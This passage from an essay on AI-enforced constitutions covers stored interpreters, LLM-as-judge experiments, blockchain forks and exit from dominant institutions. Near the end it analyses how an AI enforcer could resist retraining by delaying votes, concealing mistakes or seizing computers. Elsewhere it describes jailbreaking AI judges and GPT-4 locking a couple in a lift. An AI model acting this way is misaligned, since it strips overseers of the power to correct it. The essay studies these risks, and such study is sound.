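Grimmelmann is right about where a program's meaning comes from, but most of the contrast between programs and ordinary language remains. He accepts that once people have settled on an implementation, a program is far more definite than ordinary language. Any party to an ordinary contract can also dispute what its words mean. In one American case, a buyer who had received old stewing hens argued, unsuccessfully, that "chicken" in the contract meant a young bird. The meaning of a smart contract comes into doubt only when a whole community changes its software, which happens rarely and affects everyone at once. Grimmelmann compares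 these changes to "occasional earthquakes". An investor in The DAO could not have changed what the program did by arguing about the meaning of "split", but the operators could change it by acting together.

Whoever designs an AI-enforced constitution would have to decide whose use of words counts. In human legal systems, the meaning of a text shifts as its readers change. The US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it in public schools in 1954. The relevant words of the Fourteenth Amendment were the same, but new judges were reading them in a country that had changed. An enforcer that kept to the founders' understanding would end this kind of change.

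### A stored interpreter

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* proposes preserving that understanding by storing a mind, either the AI system that had discussed hard cases with the founders or an emulation of a founder's brain. The institution would start a fresh copy for each hard case, so that only the briefing could have changed the copy's values.

The other enforcers would need a fairly accurate idea of what the interpreter would say, a wish to comply with it, and the habit of asking when unsure, but they would not each need a perfect grasp of the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier to check than whether every enforcer holds the same complicated values. The drawback is that everything depends on one interpreter, so they suggest using several, who would settle their differences before anyone acts on the result.

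The briefing is harder to get right. An interpreter from 2040 judging a dispute in 2900 may need to learn about unfamiliar technologies and customs, and somebody has to choose what to tell it. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore brief several copies differently, giving each its own summary with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Each copy could also advise on how to brief further copies.

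New information ought to change some verdicts. A judge who bans a chemical after learning that it is poisonous has the same values as before. Finnveden and colleagues list three signs that a copy's values have drifted:

- The founders stated a value so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the better-informed copy now contradicts it.
- A less-informed copy hears a limited but faithful summary of what the better-informed copy wants, and is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken.
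- The verdict depends on something that the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

The order of the arguments is the easiest of these to test, but testing it thoroughly takes many copies. Ten arguments can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, so the institution can only try a sample. If 5% of the orders would reverse the verdict, 20 copies given randomly chosen orders would all miss the problem 36% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 90 copies.

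The test that uses a summary can raise false alarms. A judge from 1700 would probably be appalled to hear that doctors deliberately infect healthy children with a cattle disease, until somebody explained that this protects them from smallpox. Yet the summary accurately describes early smallpox vaccination. Requiring the summary to reveal a breach of a rule "never wanted broken" helps only a little, because founders would put a ban on harming children in that class.

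None of the three signs would appear if an argument changed every copy's values in the same direction, whatever the order, and still sounded acceptable in summary. It might be a sound argument that the founders would have been grateful for, or it might exploit a weakness that all the copies shared.

Hart's point about unforeseen cases also applies to stored copies of the founders. If the founders never decided between two of their aims, a copy can still give an answer, but it would be making a new decision rather than reporting an old one. Two faithful copies might decide differently depending on how they were briefed, and the institution might suspect drift even though neither copy's values had changed.

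Finnveden and colleagues say that when disagreement persists, a cautious institution could settle for an outcome that is imperfect but clearly not disastrous. If a particular argument keeps causing trouble, the institution could build weak AI systems that recognise it and keep it away from the interpreters.

### Three verdicts on the "split" function

Suppose an investor with a 100-ether share of The DAO calls its "split" function, and the call repeats 29 times before the program updates the investor's balance. A program that executes the rules literally, a judge who interprets them by their purpose, and a restored founder would each handle this differently.

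The literal program finds a recorded balance of 100 ether each time and pays each time, for a total of 3,000 ether.

A purposive judge would ask why the function existed. It let holders who disagreed with the majority leave with their own share, so the judge would allow the attacker 100 ether and refuse the other 2,900. The attacker's one respectable reply would be that the DAO's terms put its code above every description of it, so perhaps the purpose of the whole arrangement was to do without judges. An open letter of doubtful authenticity, published in the attacker's name the day after the theft, took roughly this line. The judge could answer that the clause was meant to stop anyone from relying on a loose explanation of the program, and that hardly anybody invests in a fund to reward the first person to find a mistake in its code. The judge would have to argue for this reading, though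 it seems the better one.

The restored founder has less to infer, because a mind stored in April 2016 could say whether it had meant holders to withdraw the same share thirty times. It would certainly say no. Its view of the clause is harder to predict. A copy told about the theft first might be more willing to make an exception than a copy first reminded of the promise that code would decide. If so, the founders had probably never worked out how much money they would lose for the sake of finality.

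Both the judge and the founder would probably have let the investors keep their money. The same is largely true of the thefts from Cetus, Mango Markets and Tectonic. In each case nearly everyone agreed on the purpose of the rules, and the code failed to achieve it. An enforcer that interpreted its rules by their purpose would produce far fewer absurd results, so people would have less reason to demand reversals.

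This also makes the blockchain record weaker evidence about AI-enforced institutions. The reversals mostly restored a purpose that the code had failed to serve, so they are little evidence of whether people could replace a purpose they had come to reject. The closest case to a dispute about purpose was the failed attempt in 2017 to enlarge Bitcoin's blocks so that it could handle more payments. As Grimmelmann recounts, some supporters of larger blocks ended up on a separate chain, Bitcoin Cash, with blocks of 8 and later 32 megabytes, while Bitcoin's stayed at roughly one megabyte.

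### When later generations reject the purpose

Finnveden and colleagues say that one goal an institution could preserve is to keep people revering a particular religion. Suppose the founders write this goal into their constitution, and three hundred years later hardly anyone believes in the religion.

A literal program might count attendance at a weekly service. People would sit at the back and read novels, and the program would record full compliance. A judge who interpreted the rule by its purpose would see that this wasn't reverence and stop it. The restored founder, on hearing that the faith had nearly died out, would reply that the rule was meant to prevent exactly that.

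None of the signs of drift would appear, because the verdict matches a value the founders stated clearly, less-informed copies reach the same verdict, and the order of the arguments doesn't change it. The interpreter is working as intended, but it gives the citizens no relief.

They are worse off than under the literal program, which at least left them a loophole. People have often coped with rules they disliked by obeying only the wording. When the medieval church forbade lending at interest, merchants combined a partnership, an insurance policy and a sale of future profits. Each contract was lawful by itself, and together they paid the investor a fixed return that looked much like interest. A judge who looked only at the separate contracts would allow this, but one who considered the purpose of the ban would not. The ability to interpret rules by their purpose, which would have saved The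 DAO's investors, would also close this loophole.

Fidelity to the founders' purposes helps a later generation that disagrees with them about facts. If the founders required worship because they thought unbelief led to crime, three peaceful centuries without belief might persuade a restored founder to drop the requirement. If they valued worship for its own sake, no evidence would help. The founders could also have chosen a broader aim, such as Finnveden and colleagues' example of ensuring that future decisions are made democratically. An interpreter faithful to that aim would have to accept reforms that would have horrified the founders themselves. Many founders would want both their broad aims and their particular rules, and may never have noticed that the two could conflict, which is Hart's problem again.

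### Interpretation as an escape route

People who can't change a rule can still try to persuade whoever applies it. A stored interpreter would consider arguments about facts and consequences, and arguments that a rule no longer serves its purpose. But the tests for drift are designed to detect arguments that the purpose itself is wrong. A filter that kept troublesome arguments away from the interpreters would make reform even harder, because it would be most likely to block the arguments that worked.

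Another kind of relief is equity, which means making an exception where a general rule gives an unjust result. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general and therefore sometimes go wrong. He thought a judge should then correct the law by deciding what the lawmaker would have said if present. This is close to a description of the restored founder, and like the restored founder, it can excuse only the people whom the lawmaker would have excused.

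Human enforcers have sometimes gone beyond interpreting a law by its purpose and deliberately avoided applying it. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries often valued goods that were plainly worth more at 39 shillings because they thought the punishment too harsh, though everyone in court knew the valuation was false. An AI enforcer aligned with the statute would have no such motive to falsify a finding.

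Enforcers and private parties can also choose not to enforce a rule. Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, argues that smart contracts ignore much of what people do with ordinary ones. People include terms they know no court would enforce, such as the penalties for infidelity in some marriage contracts, to express what they expect of each other. They also leave terms vague on purpose. The sociologist Stewart Macaulay interviewed businessmen for a study published in 1963 and found that many did this even with a lot of money at stake, because insisting on detail suggested distrust. And people often decline to enforce terms that a court would uphold, because they value a good relationship more than winning.

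A literal program cannot overlook a breach when the parties would prefer to. Levy mentions lenders who fit cars with a device that stops the engine from starting as soon as the borrower misses a payment. An AI enforcer could recognise that a landlord would rather wait three days for the rent than lose a good tenant, and it could act only when somebody complained. For private agreements, then, much of Levy's criticism of literal code does not apply to an enforcer that understands people.

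Her point about cost is harder to answer. Going to court is slow and expensive, which keeps poor people from claiming what others owe them but also gives them a "buffer" against their own creditors. An AI enforcer would make enforcement cheap, so the buffer would last only if the rules provided for one. In public law, too, old laws in human states often fall out of use because police and prosecutors have other priorities. Under an AI enforcer, a neglected law would stay in force indefinitely unless the founders had wanted neglected laws to lapse.

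Equity and tolerated non-enforcement would thus survive to the extent that the founders approved of them. Relief that came from the enforcers' own opinions, such as the jury's valuation of 39 shillings, would disappear. Recent experiments offer some evidence on whether AI models' decisions in a case reflect opinions of this sort.

### Experiments with AI models as judges

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court assesses her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 when the judges took part. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

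In half of the versions, the case is heard in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In the other half, it is heard in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that state to be the one where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

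GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, and the human judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Sympathy for one party had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges. But the judges applied the cap in only 31% of cases, when the law required it in 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's firm rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages, and that the looser standard made it easier to justify not doing so. If so, these judges used interpretation to avoid applying the law, which GPT-5 did not do.

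Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but other models did less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the shared home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. Some of the weaker models also avoided the cap, much as the judges did.

The gap between GPT-5 and the judges is probably smaller than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer. If it allows more than one, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Finally, 200 runs of one model are more like 200 answers from one person than one answer each from 200 people.

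In a related experiment, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) ran GPT-4o 100 times on an appeal in a war-crimes case and compared its decisions with those of 31 federal judges and 91 law students from two earlier studies. When precedent favoured upholding the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld it every time, the students 91% of the time and the judges about 40%. Posner and Saran could not prompt the model to decide more like the judges. They suggest that it may have learned too well from texts in which judges claim only to follow the law, or that its developers may have trained it to respect the rule of law.

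Founders who wanted a faithful enforcer would welcome these results more than reformers would. But both cases came with full briefs and a result the designers considered correct. Experiments with less detailed questions have had worse results. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in a set of hypothetical disputes. The models often answered the same question differently on different runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and some did so for up to half of the questions. An institution that tested a stored interpreter and got this result would have to conclude that the interpreter's verdicts depended on something irrelevant.

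*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested language models on yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language. Some models gave nearly the same answer whatever the scenario, and even GPT-4's answer could change with the wording of the question. The models' agreement with people's judgements was moderate at best. American judges have already put such questions to chatbots. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained".

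These were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-5's perfect score suggests that instability is shrinking. But better models would not settle how broadly to read a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had told GPT-4 that there was a deadly epidemic and an order to stay indoors. It interpreted the rule by its purpose, but much too broadly, and locked a couple in the lift for their own safety. It let them out later, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

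He and colleagues tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots. The first rewrote ambiguous rules until a panel of AI models agreed more often about them, and the second told the models which method of interpretation to use. Both made the models' judgements significantly more consistent. So the founders of an AI-enforced institution would have to choose a method of interpretation as well as a set of rules, and that choice could matter as much as many of the rules. Consistency would not show that they had chosen well, since every model on a panel could make the same mistake and lock the couple in the lift.

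### Gaming an AI judge

The experiments also included no one trying to trick the model. Buterin discussed that danger in *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications* (January 2024). He was most cautious about using AI as part of a system's rules, for instance as a judge inside a smart contract. If the model is secret, nobody can check how it decides, but if it is public, an attacker can run a private copy, try inputs until one fools it, and then submit that input to the real judge.

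Suppose that only one misleading argument in a million would work. An attacker with a private copy of the model could test ten million arguments and expect to find about ten that worked. If the model were secret, the attacker would have to test each argument by filing it in a real case, which costs money and attracts attention.

Buterin repeated the warning on 13 September 2025, after a software founder showed how attackers could use a new ChatGPT feature to steal users' confidential data. In a post reproduced by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he wrote that if an AI system hands out funding, people will put a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions) plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can. He preferred an open market where anyone could contribute models, with human juries making spot checks.

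Some blockchain developers are building AI adjudicators. GenLayer, for example, is a network whose contracts can include instructions in ordinary language. One validator uses a language model to propose a result, other validators use their own models to decide whether it is acceptable, and an appeal brings in a larger panel. Using different models should help, because a text that causes one model to reach a wrong result may not work on the others. People still run the validators, so they could fork such a network if its AI judges made serious errors.

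Restarting a stored interpreter for every case protects it from drift, but also erases its memory of earlier attempts to trick it. Someone who found a misleading argument that worked could use it again the next day on an identical copy. The institution would need other systems to record past attempts and screen new ones. It could also keep the interpreter's weights secret, but its citizens would then have to trust a judge they could not examine.

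Deceiving the interpreter would be much like exploiting a flaw in a smart contract. A reformer could do it without anyone's permission and might win a single case. But the deception would change a rule permanently only if it kept working after the institution noticed and investigated the result, and a verdict that openly contradicted the constitution would be hard to overlook.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

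Developers who prefer dry code can also avoid absurd results through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof can cover every input the specification allows.

Such proofs have taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI models that write proofs could greatly reduce that work.

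Trying to prove the code correct could have saved The DAO if its developers had specified that no holder may ever withdraw more than their share. The proof would have failed at "split" and exposed the flaw. But somebody would have had to think to write that requirement down. As Grimmelmann points out, no proof can establish that a specification corresponds to anything in the outside world. Mango's program could have met a sensible specification to lend against the reported market price, and Eisenberg would still have emptied it.

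Verification would help an AI-enforced institution check the software around its enforcers, such as the program that stores the interpreter and starts an exact copy. It could not prove that the interpreter reads the constitution correctly, because that would require specifying the correct reading in every possible case, and founders who could do that would not need an interpreter. Easier proofs would also leave fewer flaws in dry code for anyone to exploit, including people like the volunteers who in 2016 used the same flaw as the thief to get the investors' money out.

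## Copying the system and leaving it

People who can't change a rule or find a flaw in it may still be able to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes shops or a member resigns. Voice means staying and trying to improve things by complaining, voting or protesting.

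Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. He thought this was partly because the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched to lorries, while the government covered the railway's losses. Leaving also usually means giving something up. A member who resigns from a club loses the use of the clubhouse, and an emigrant who owns a farm has to leave the land behind.

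### What a fork copies

A fork is an unusual kind of exit because the people who leave take a complete copy of the record with them, including every balance and smart contract up to the moment of the split. They need nobody's permission, since the ledger and its software are public. CoinDesk (2017) called a fork "a bloodless, 21st-century form of secession", which gives a minority a third option besides persuading the majority or adapting to it.

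Supporters of larger Bitcoin blocks copied the system and left it when they created Bitcoin Cash in 2017. According to Fortune (2017), the average fee for a Bitcoin transaction had risen from pennies to a peak of more than $5 that June. After years of argument, the supporters gave up trying to change Bitcoin, split the ledger and let the market choose between the two versions.

A fork changes a rule for the community as a whole only if most people move to the new branch, as they did after the DAO theft. If only a minority moves, the old rule stays in force for everyone else, as Bitcoin's limit on block size did.

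### Competition between forks

Abadi and Brunnermeier (2018), in *Blockchain Economics*, model mathematically how copying the record affects competition. In their model, users choose between an established ledger and a rival that may offer better terms. They are reluctant to switch because they may have something valuable recorded only on the old ledger, and because each of them wants to use the ledger the others use.

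Suppose an online marketplace has 1,000 sellers. Half are established, with customer reviews worth $500 a year to each seller, and the other half are new. A rival site charges $100 a year less. The established sellers stay to keep their reviews, and the new ones stay because buyers go where the established sellers are. The old marketplace can therefore overcharge all 1,000. If the rival could copy the reviews, nobody would lose anything by moving along with the others. In Abadi and Brunnermeier's model, when records can be copied this way, users settle on whichever ledger has the better terms.

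Similarly, they find that people are more likely to adopt a new currency if they already own some of it. A fork gives the new coins to every holder of the old ones.

These results depend on anyone being free to become a record-keeper. On a "permissioned" blockchain, a fixed group of known organisations writes the ledger, and its members can agree to ignore any fork that would reduce their fees. A member who breaks the agreement collects all of the lower fees for one period, but afterwards everyone moves to the new branch and shares the lower fees. Let *M* be the number of members, and let δ be the value that each puts on a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. The agreement can hold if

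old fees ÷ new fees ≥ δ + (1 − δ)*M*.

With ten members and δ at 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.45, so the group can block any fork that would cut fees by at least about a third. With 1,000 members it is almost 51, and the group can block only forks that would cut fees by at least 98%. With a single member it is exactly 1, so a lone record-keeper has no reason to accept any fork that pays it less. An AI enforcer would not work for fees, but it too would have no competitor that might accept a fork it rejected.

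### A coin, a dollar token and a house

How much a fork duplicates depends on what the ledger records. Suppose a blockchain lists Ana as the owner of 100 of the chain's own coins, 10,000 tokens that a company promises to exchange for a dollar each, and the title to her house. The operators then disagree about a rule, and the chain splits into an East branch and a West branch. Both branches list Ana as the owner of all three.

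Ana has 100 coins on each branch. A coin is only an entry that other people accept, so both sets are real as long as both branches have users. Buyers will price the two coins separately, and the price on a deserted branch may be close to zero, so holding both sets does not make her twice as rich.

She also appears to have 20,000 dollar tokens, but the company still has only $10,000 in the bank to pay her, so it will have to choose which branch's tokens to honour. Tether and Circle faced this choice in 2022, when Ethereum changed to proof of stake and some miners kept a proof-of-work branch going. Both companies had announced beforehand that they would honour only the tokens on the proof-of-stake branch. The copied tokens on the miners' branch were worthless because no dollars backed them, and so was any loan contract that held them as security, even though the fork had copied its code exactly.

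There is only one house, which causes no trouble while both branches name Ana as its owner. Then she sells it to Ben on the East branch and to Carla on the West branch, and each buyer has a flawless title. A court or land registry has to decide between them, and the police have to enforce the decision if the loser won't leave.

Abadi and Brunnermeier describe this as a difference between ownership and possession. A blockchain can transfer ownership of a car, but it can't check who has the car. Somebody else has to enforce possession, and that enforcer can't promise to honour every branch of a fork, because two branches may assign the same car to different people. Abadi and Brunnermeier prove that an equilibrium then always exists in which everyone uses the branch the enforcer prefers. The enforcer only has to announce that it will ignore titles on the other branch, since nobody wants the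 title to a car that the police will give to someone else.

This result shows that an enforcer can dictate the choice, but not that it always will. In the model, the enforcer earns fees from users and loses them if they leave, so users who could all move together would have some power over it. The prospect of losing fees also keeps the enforcer honest. Abadi and Brunnermeier find that it is often cheaper to have a single body keep the record and enforce it, because the fear of losing one large income can deter both false entries and neglect. An AI enforcer that controlled its own land, power stations and factories would have no such income to lose.

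They also consider countries where property rights are weak. A blockchain could help if the government is merely bad at keeping records. But if the government refuses to enforce some people's rights, a perfect public record of those rights is useless.

### The decline of forking

*Disruptive Secession Displaced* (2026) finds that people have used hard forks less as cryptocurrency networks have matured. It draws on a coded chronology of forks and on family trees of the software behind the largest networks. Early commentators saw forking as an easy and credible way for dissatisfied groups to leave.

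The study attributes the decline to the growing cost of leaving. Exchanges, wallet makers, token issuers and other businesses have made investments in a mature network that pay off only there. The network also has a large stock of dollar tokens. These costs arise partly because businesses invest more in a network whose institutions look stable, and their investments then make a split more expensive. When Ethereum changed to proof of stake, for instance, these businesses coordinated on the new version, which made it harder for anyone to succeed with a separate branch. An early network held little except its own coins, which a fork copies. Much of what people value on a mature network consists of promises, like those behind Ana's dollar tokens, and a fork can't make the issuer honor both copies.

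An attempt to split Bitcoin in August 2026 failed within hours. Supporters of a proposal called BIP-110 wanted to ban images, text and other non-financial data from transactions for a year to reduce congestion and fees. The proposal was a soft fork, which splits the chain if it lacks majority support, because its supporters reject blocks that everyone else accepts. Monitor's *Napad na Bitcoin hitro propadel* (2026) reports that the proposal had the support of 2.53% of Bitcoin's computing power but needed 55%. In its first eight hours, the new branch produced two blocks, while the main chain produced almost fifty.

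The branch had copied Bitcoin's mining difficulty but had hardly any of its miners. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. At the branch's rate of two blocks every eight hours, it would have taken 336 days. Selling the new coins was also dangerous, because the same transaction could be valid on the main chain, so a seller might accidentally give away real bitcoins too. Better preparation would have solved part of this. Bitcoin Cash's developers had included a rule in 2017 that quickly lowered the difficulty if blocks came too slowly, though no rule would have supplied the users the branch lacked.

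*Disruptive Secession Displaced* lists three things people now do instead of splitting a network. Some copy its software but start with an empty ledger, which gives up the advantage of a copied record. Others build a subsidiary network on top of an existing one, as Arbitrum's developers did on Ethereum. And some independent networks have become subsidiaries of a larger one, as Celo did in 2025. A subsidiary can set its own rules for many purposes, but it still depends on the network beneath it.

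These substitutes also have drawbacks. BIS's *Blockchain consensus mechanisms and fragmentation* (2026) describes how the spread of separate chains and subsidiary networks scatters assets among them. Services called bridges can move assets between them, but users have to trust whoever runs the bridge.

Fewer forks could also mean that people are more content, or that the threat of a fork is now enough to win concessions. The growing difficulty of forking explains the BIP-110 failure better, since its supporters were discontented enough to leave but did not succeed. Operators who agree with each other can still override a rule, as those on Cronos did the same month. But dissenters without a majority were already becoming less able to leave with a usable copy of the system before anyone had built an AI enforcer.

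### A second enforcer

Some citizens of an AI-enforced state might object to its constitution and copy both the text and the enforcer's weights. Copying the text is the easy part. Liberia's founders modelled their 1847 constitution closely on that of the United States, but they also needed territory, and other people already lived there.

The weights would be harder to reuse. The DAO's program had no goal of its own and ran equally well on both of Ethereum's branches, but a faithful copy of the enforcer would share the original's goal of upholding the original constitution. It would have reason to report the dissidents as soon as they switched it on, so they would have to retrain it to uphold an amended constitution. This would take skill and a lot of computing power, and the result would be the kind of disloyal machine that MacAskill's constitutional AGI is supposed to look for.

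If citizens succeeded in copying the enforcer with an amended constitution, there would be two enforcers. The original would still control the same police robots, power stations and land as before. If it had a million chips and the copy had a thousand, the copy could reason just as well about any one question but could do only a thousandth as much work. On a blockchain, users can make a new branch real by agreeing to treat it as real. Here, even if every citizen agreed that the amended constitution was the true one, the original enforcer would still control the territory.

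A copy might still be of some use for matters that need only agreement. Religious courts, such as the Jewish *beth din*, settle business disputes between people who have accepted their authority. The dissidents could likewise ask their amended copy to judge disputes among themselves, if the original allowed it. But if the loser refused to pay, only the original could make them.

### Emigration and rival states

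People who can't take a copy of their state with them can try to leave its territory. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between its founding in 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. After that, few could leave until September 1989, when Hungary began letting East Germans cross its border into Austria. Hungary did this by suspending a 1969 treaty in which it had promised not to let them through.

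In a 1993 essay on East Germany, Hirschman wrote that exit had weakened voice for decades, because many likely critics of the government moved west or hoped to. But in 1989 the two reinforced each other. Seeing thousands of people leave alarmed many who wanted to stay, and some of them joined the protests. An open border can thus lead to changes in the rules at home as well as offer relief to those who leave.

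All this depended on having another state to go to. Under a dominant institution there might be none, since Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could stop anyone from building a rival. Rivals might also fall behind without being stopped. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects that once AI systems speed up the development of better AI, growth could be faster than exponential, so that even a small lead becomes decisive.

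To see why, imagine two countries that go through the same growth six months apart. If each doubles its output every year, the leader's output will always be about 1.4 times the follower's. Now suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. After 18 months, the leader's output is twice the follower's, and after 22 and a half months, it is almost five times the follower's. Limits on energy and materials would eventually slow this growth, but possibly not before the leader could stop the follower from catching up.

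The leader could also use each period in power to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A border closed for a decade as an emergency measure could stay closed in the same way.

A dominant institution might also leave the border open because nobody wanted to cross it. MacAskill points out that most beings created after AGI will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and that people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler certain that the population would never rebel would have no need to watch it and would lose nothing by letting people leave.

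Founders could sincerely put a right to leave into the constitution, but an enforcer would have to decide whether they had meant it. The Soviet constitutions of 1936 and 1977 gave every republic the right to secede freely, yet for decades no republic could use it. An AI enforcer that followed the text literally would have let Estonia secede on the day it asked, while one that consulted a stored copy of the founders would probably have learned that they did not intend the clause to be used.

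### Leaving for space

If somebody controlled the whole Earth, space would be the only place left to go. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build up an industry, and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

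The estimate makes escape look easy, but mainly for those who already control energy on that scale. Dividing an hour of the Sun's output among 100 billion spacecraft, one for each star, gives each about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, roughly what the world now uses in eight days. A future group of dissidents might have enough energy for one launch, but would have difficulty hiding it.

A head start might not help dissidents much either. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, a journey that would take them 8.4 years at half the speed of light. A spacecraft from the institution travelling at 90% of the speed of light would take 4.7 years, so it could leave more than three and a half years later and still arrive first.

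The institution would have a strong reason to bother. MacAskill thinks star systems may turn out to be "defense-dominant", meaning that holding one is much easier than conquering it. If so, a single group that got away and settled might be able to keep its new home, and its own constitution, forever. A dominant institution that wanted to prevent this would have to act before the settlers were established, either by stopping the launch or by claiming the nearby systems first. (What it might do to people who left anyway is a question about its use of force.)

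If the institution acted too late, the result could be just as permanent. One example of lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues give is a future in which many independent groups have set out in different directions and can never coordinate again. No single constitution would govern them all, but nobody could later get them to agree on, for example, a ban on a dangerous weapon.

### Several lasting states

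Perhaps no institution will become dominant. MacAskill thinks several powers could last side by side if defence remained much easier than attack. In the past, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way to overcome them. But a civilisation that had already made every major invention would have no new weapons to upset the balance. Each state could then keep its territory indefinitely, so how people first divided up land or star systems would matter enormously. They might let the first to arrive keep what they found, hold an auction, or follow some principle of fairness.

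People in such a world might be free to leave their state but find that no other state would admit them. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that when residents can easily move between towns, they can choose the one whose taxes and services suit them best. Towns that want residents then have a reason to offer what people like. But towns want residents largely because residents work and pay taxes. A state in which AI systems did all the work would gain little from newcomers, who would still need land and energy.

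Emigrants also have less choice than people who fork a blockchain, because a fork can introduce a rule that no existing chain has, while emigrants can only choose among existing states. If twenty states held all the territory, people who wanted a twenty-first constitution would need one of those states to give up some land. Emigration could even make each constitution harder to reform, because the people most likely to demand changes would be the first to leave, as happened with the customers of Nigeria's railway.

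The states could also agree to keep each other's citizens out. In Abadi and Brunnermeier's model, a group of record-keepers can block a fork more easily when it has few members and they care about the future. As δ, the weight they give to the future, approaches 1, the advantage the old arrangement needs over the new one shrinks towards zero, however many members there are. States that expected to last for a million years would have good reason to be patient, though they would be guarding territory rather than fees.

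Agreements to stop each other's citizens from leaving used to depend on governments that could change their minds, as Hungary's did in 1989 when it let East Germans cross into Austria. If Hungary and East Germany had signed one of the AGI-enforced treaties that MacAskill describes, the border guards would have been machines built to enforce the treaty, and the Hungarian government could not have ordered them to stand aside. States could use the same kind of treaty to guarantee that people may leave and that some state must admit them, but they would have to agree on this while they could still change their constitutions.

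## Active resistance and the time available to object

AI border guards built to enforce a treaty might refuse an order to stand aside, and might also try to stop their government from ending the treaty. No blockchain program has resisted people in this way, so the record of blockchain reversals contains no example of people overcoming such resistance.

### Obstacles, defenders and enforcers that resist

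A rule can last simply because it is hard to change. Replacing a smart contract's code takes a lot of organising, but the contract does nothing to make the replacement harder.

A rule can also last because people defend it, as Bitcoin's core developers defended the limit on block size in 2017. Defenders can answer arguments and outlast their opponents, but they can change their minds, lose interest or die.

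An AI enforcer could also actively resist reform. It might delay a vote, conceal a mistake that would discredit it, or take over the computers that people need to retrain it. Reformers who had persuaded every other citizen would still have to overcome the enforcer.

Some founders would ask the AI to resist change. In the scheme MacAskill describes, the AGI stops anyone who tries to build disloyal police or military machines. But according to an old argument in AI safety, an enforcer might resist change even if its founders never asked it to and had hoped that later generations would amend the constitution.

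### Why an agent would protect its goal

An early version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008 on "basic AI drives". By a drive he meant a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers counteract it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea but disliked the word. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, he pointed out, though filing them helps with most other plans. For an AI enforcer, the argument needs five premises:

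1. The enforcer has a goal about the future, such as keeping a constitution in force for as long as possible.
2. It chooses actions by predicting their results and judging those results by the goal it has now.
3. It will do more for this goal in future if it still has the goal than if somebody has replaced it.
4. It can foresee an attempt to replace the goal and has some way of preventing it.
5. By the standard of its present goal, preventing the attempt costs less than allowing it.

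If all five hold, the enforcer will try to prevent the change. Suppose a constitution bans gambling, and the citizens want to retrain the enforcer to permit it. The enforcer predicts that gambling will stay rare if it keeps its goal and become common if it doesn't. It would be content with casinos after the retraining, but that doesn't give it a reason to agree now, because it judges both futures by its current goal.

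Telling the enforcer that its makers had made a mistake would not help either. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains that even if an agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still judges the proposed correction by the goal they actually gave it.

Bostrom considers goal preservation a more basic motive than survival, at least for software. A program that can copy itself loses little when one computer shuts down, provided another copy continues with the same goal. So an AI enforcer might let technicians switch it off for maintenance but still resist an attempt to retrain it.

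He also describes situations in which an agent would change its own goals. One is when others can inspect its goals and will only make a deal with an agent they can trust. A dominant institution would rarely need such a deal. Another is when the agent has a goal about what kind of agent to be. Founders could deliberately give an institution such a goal.

### How much depends on the goal

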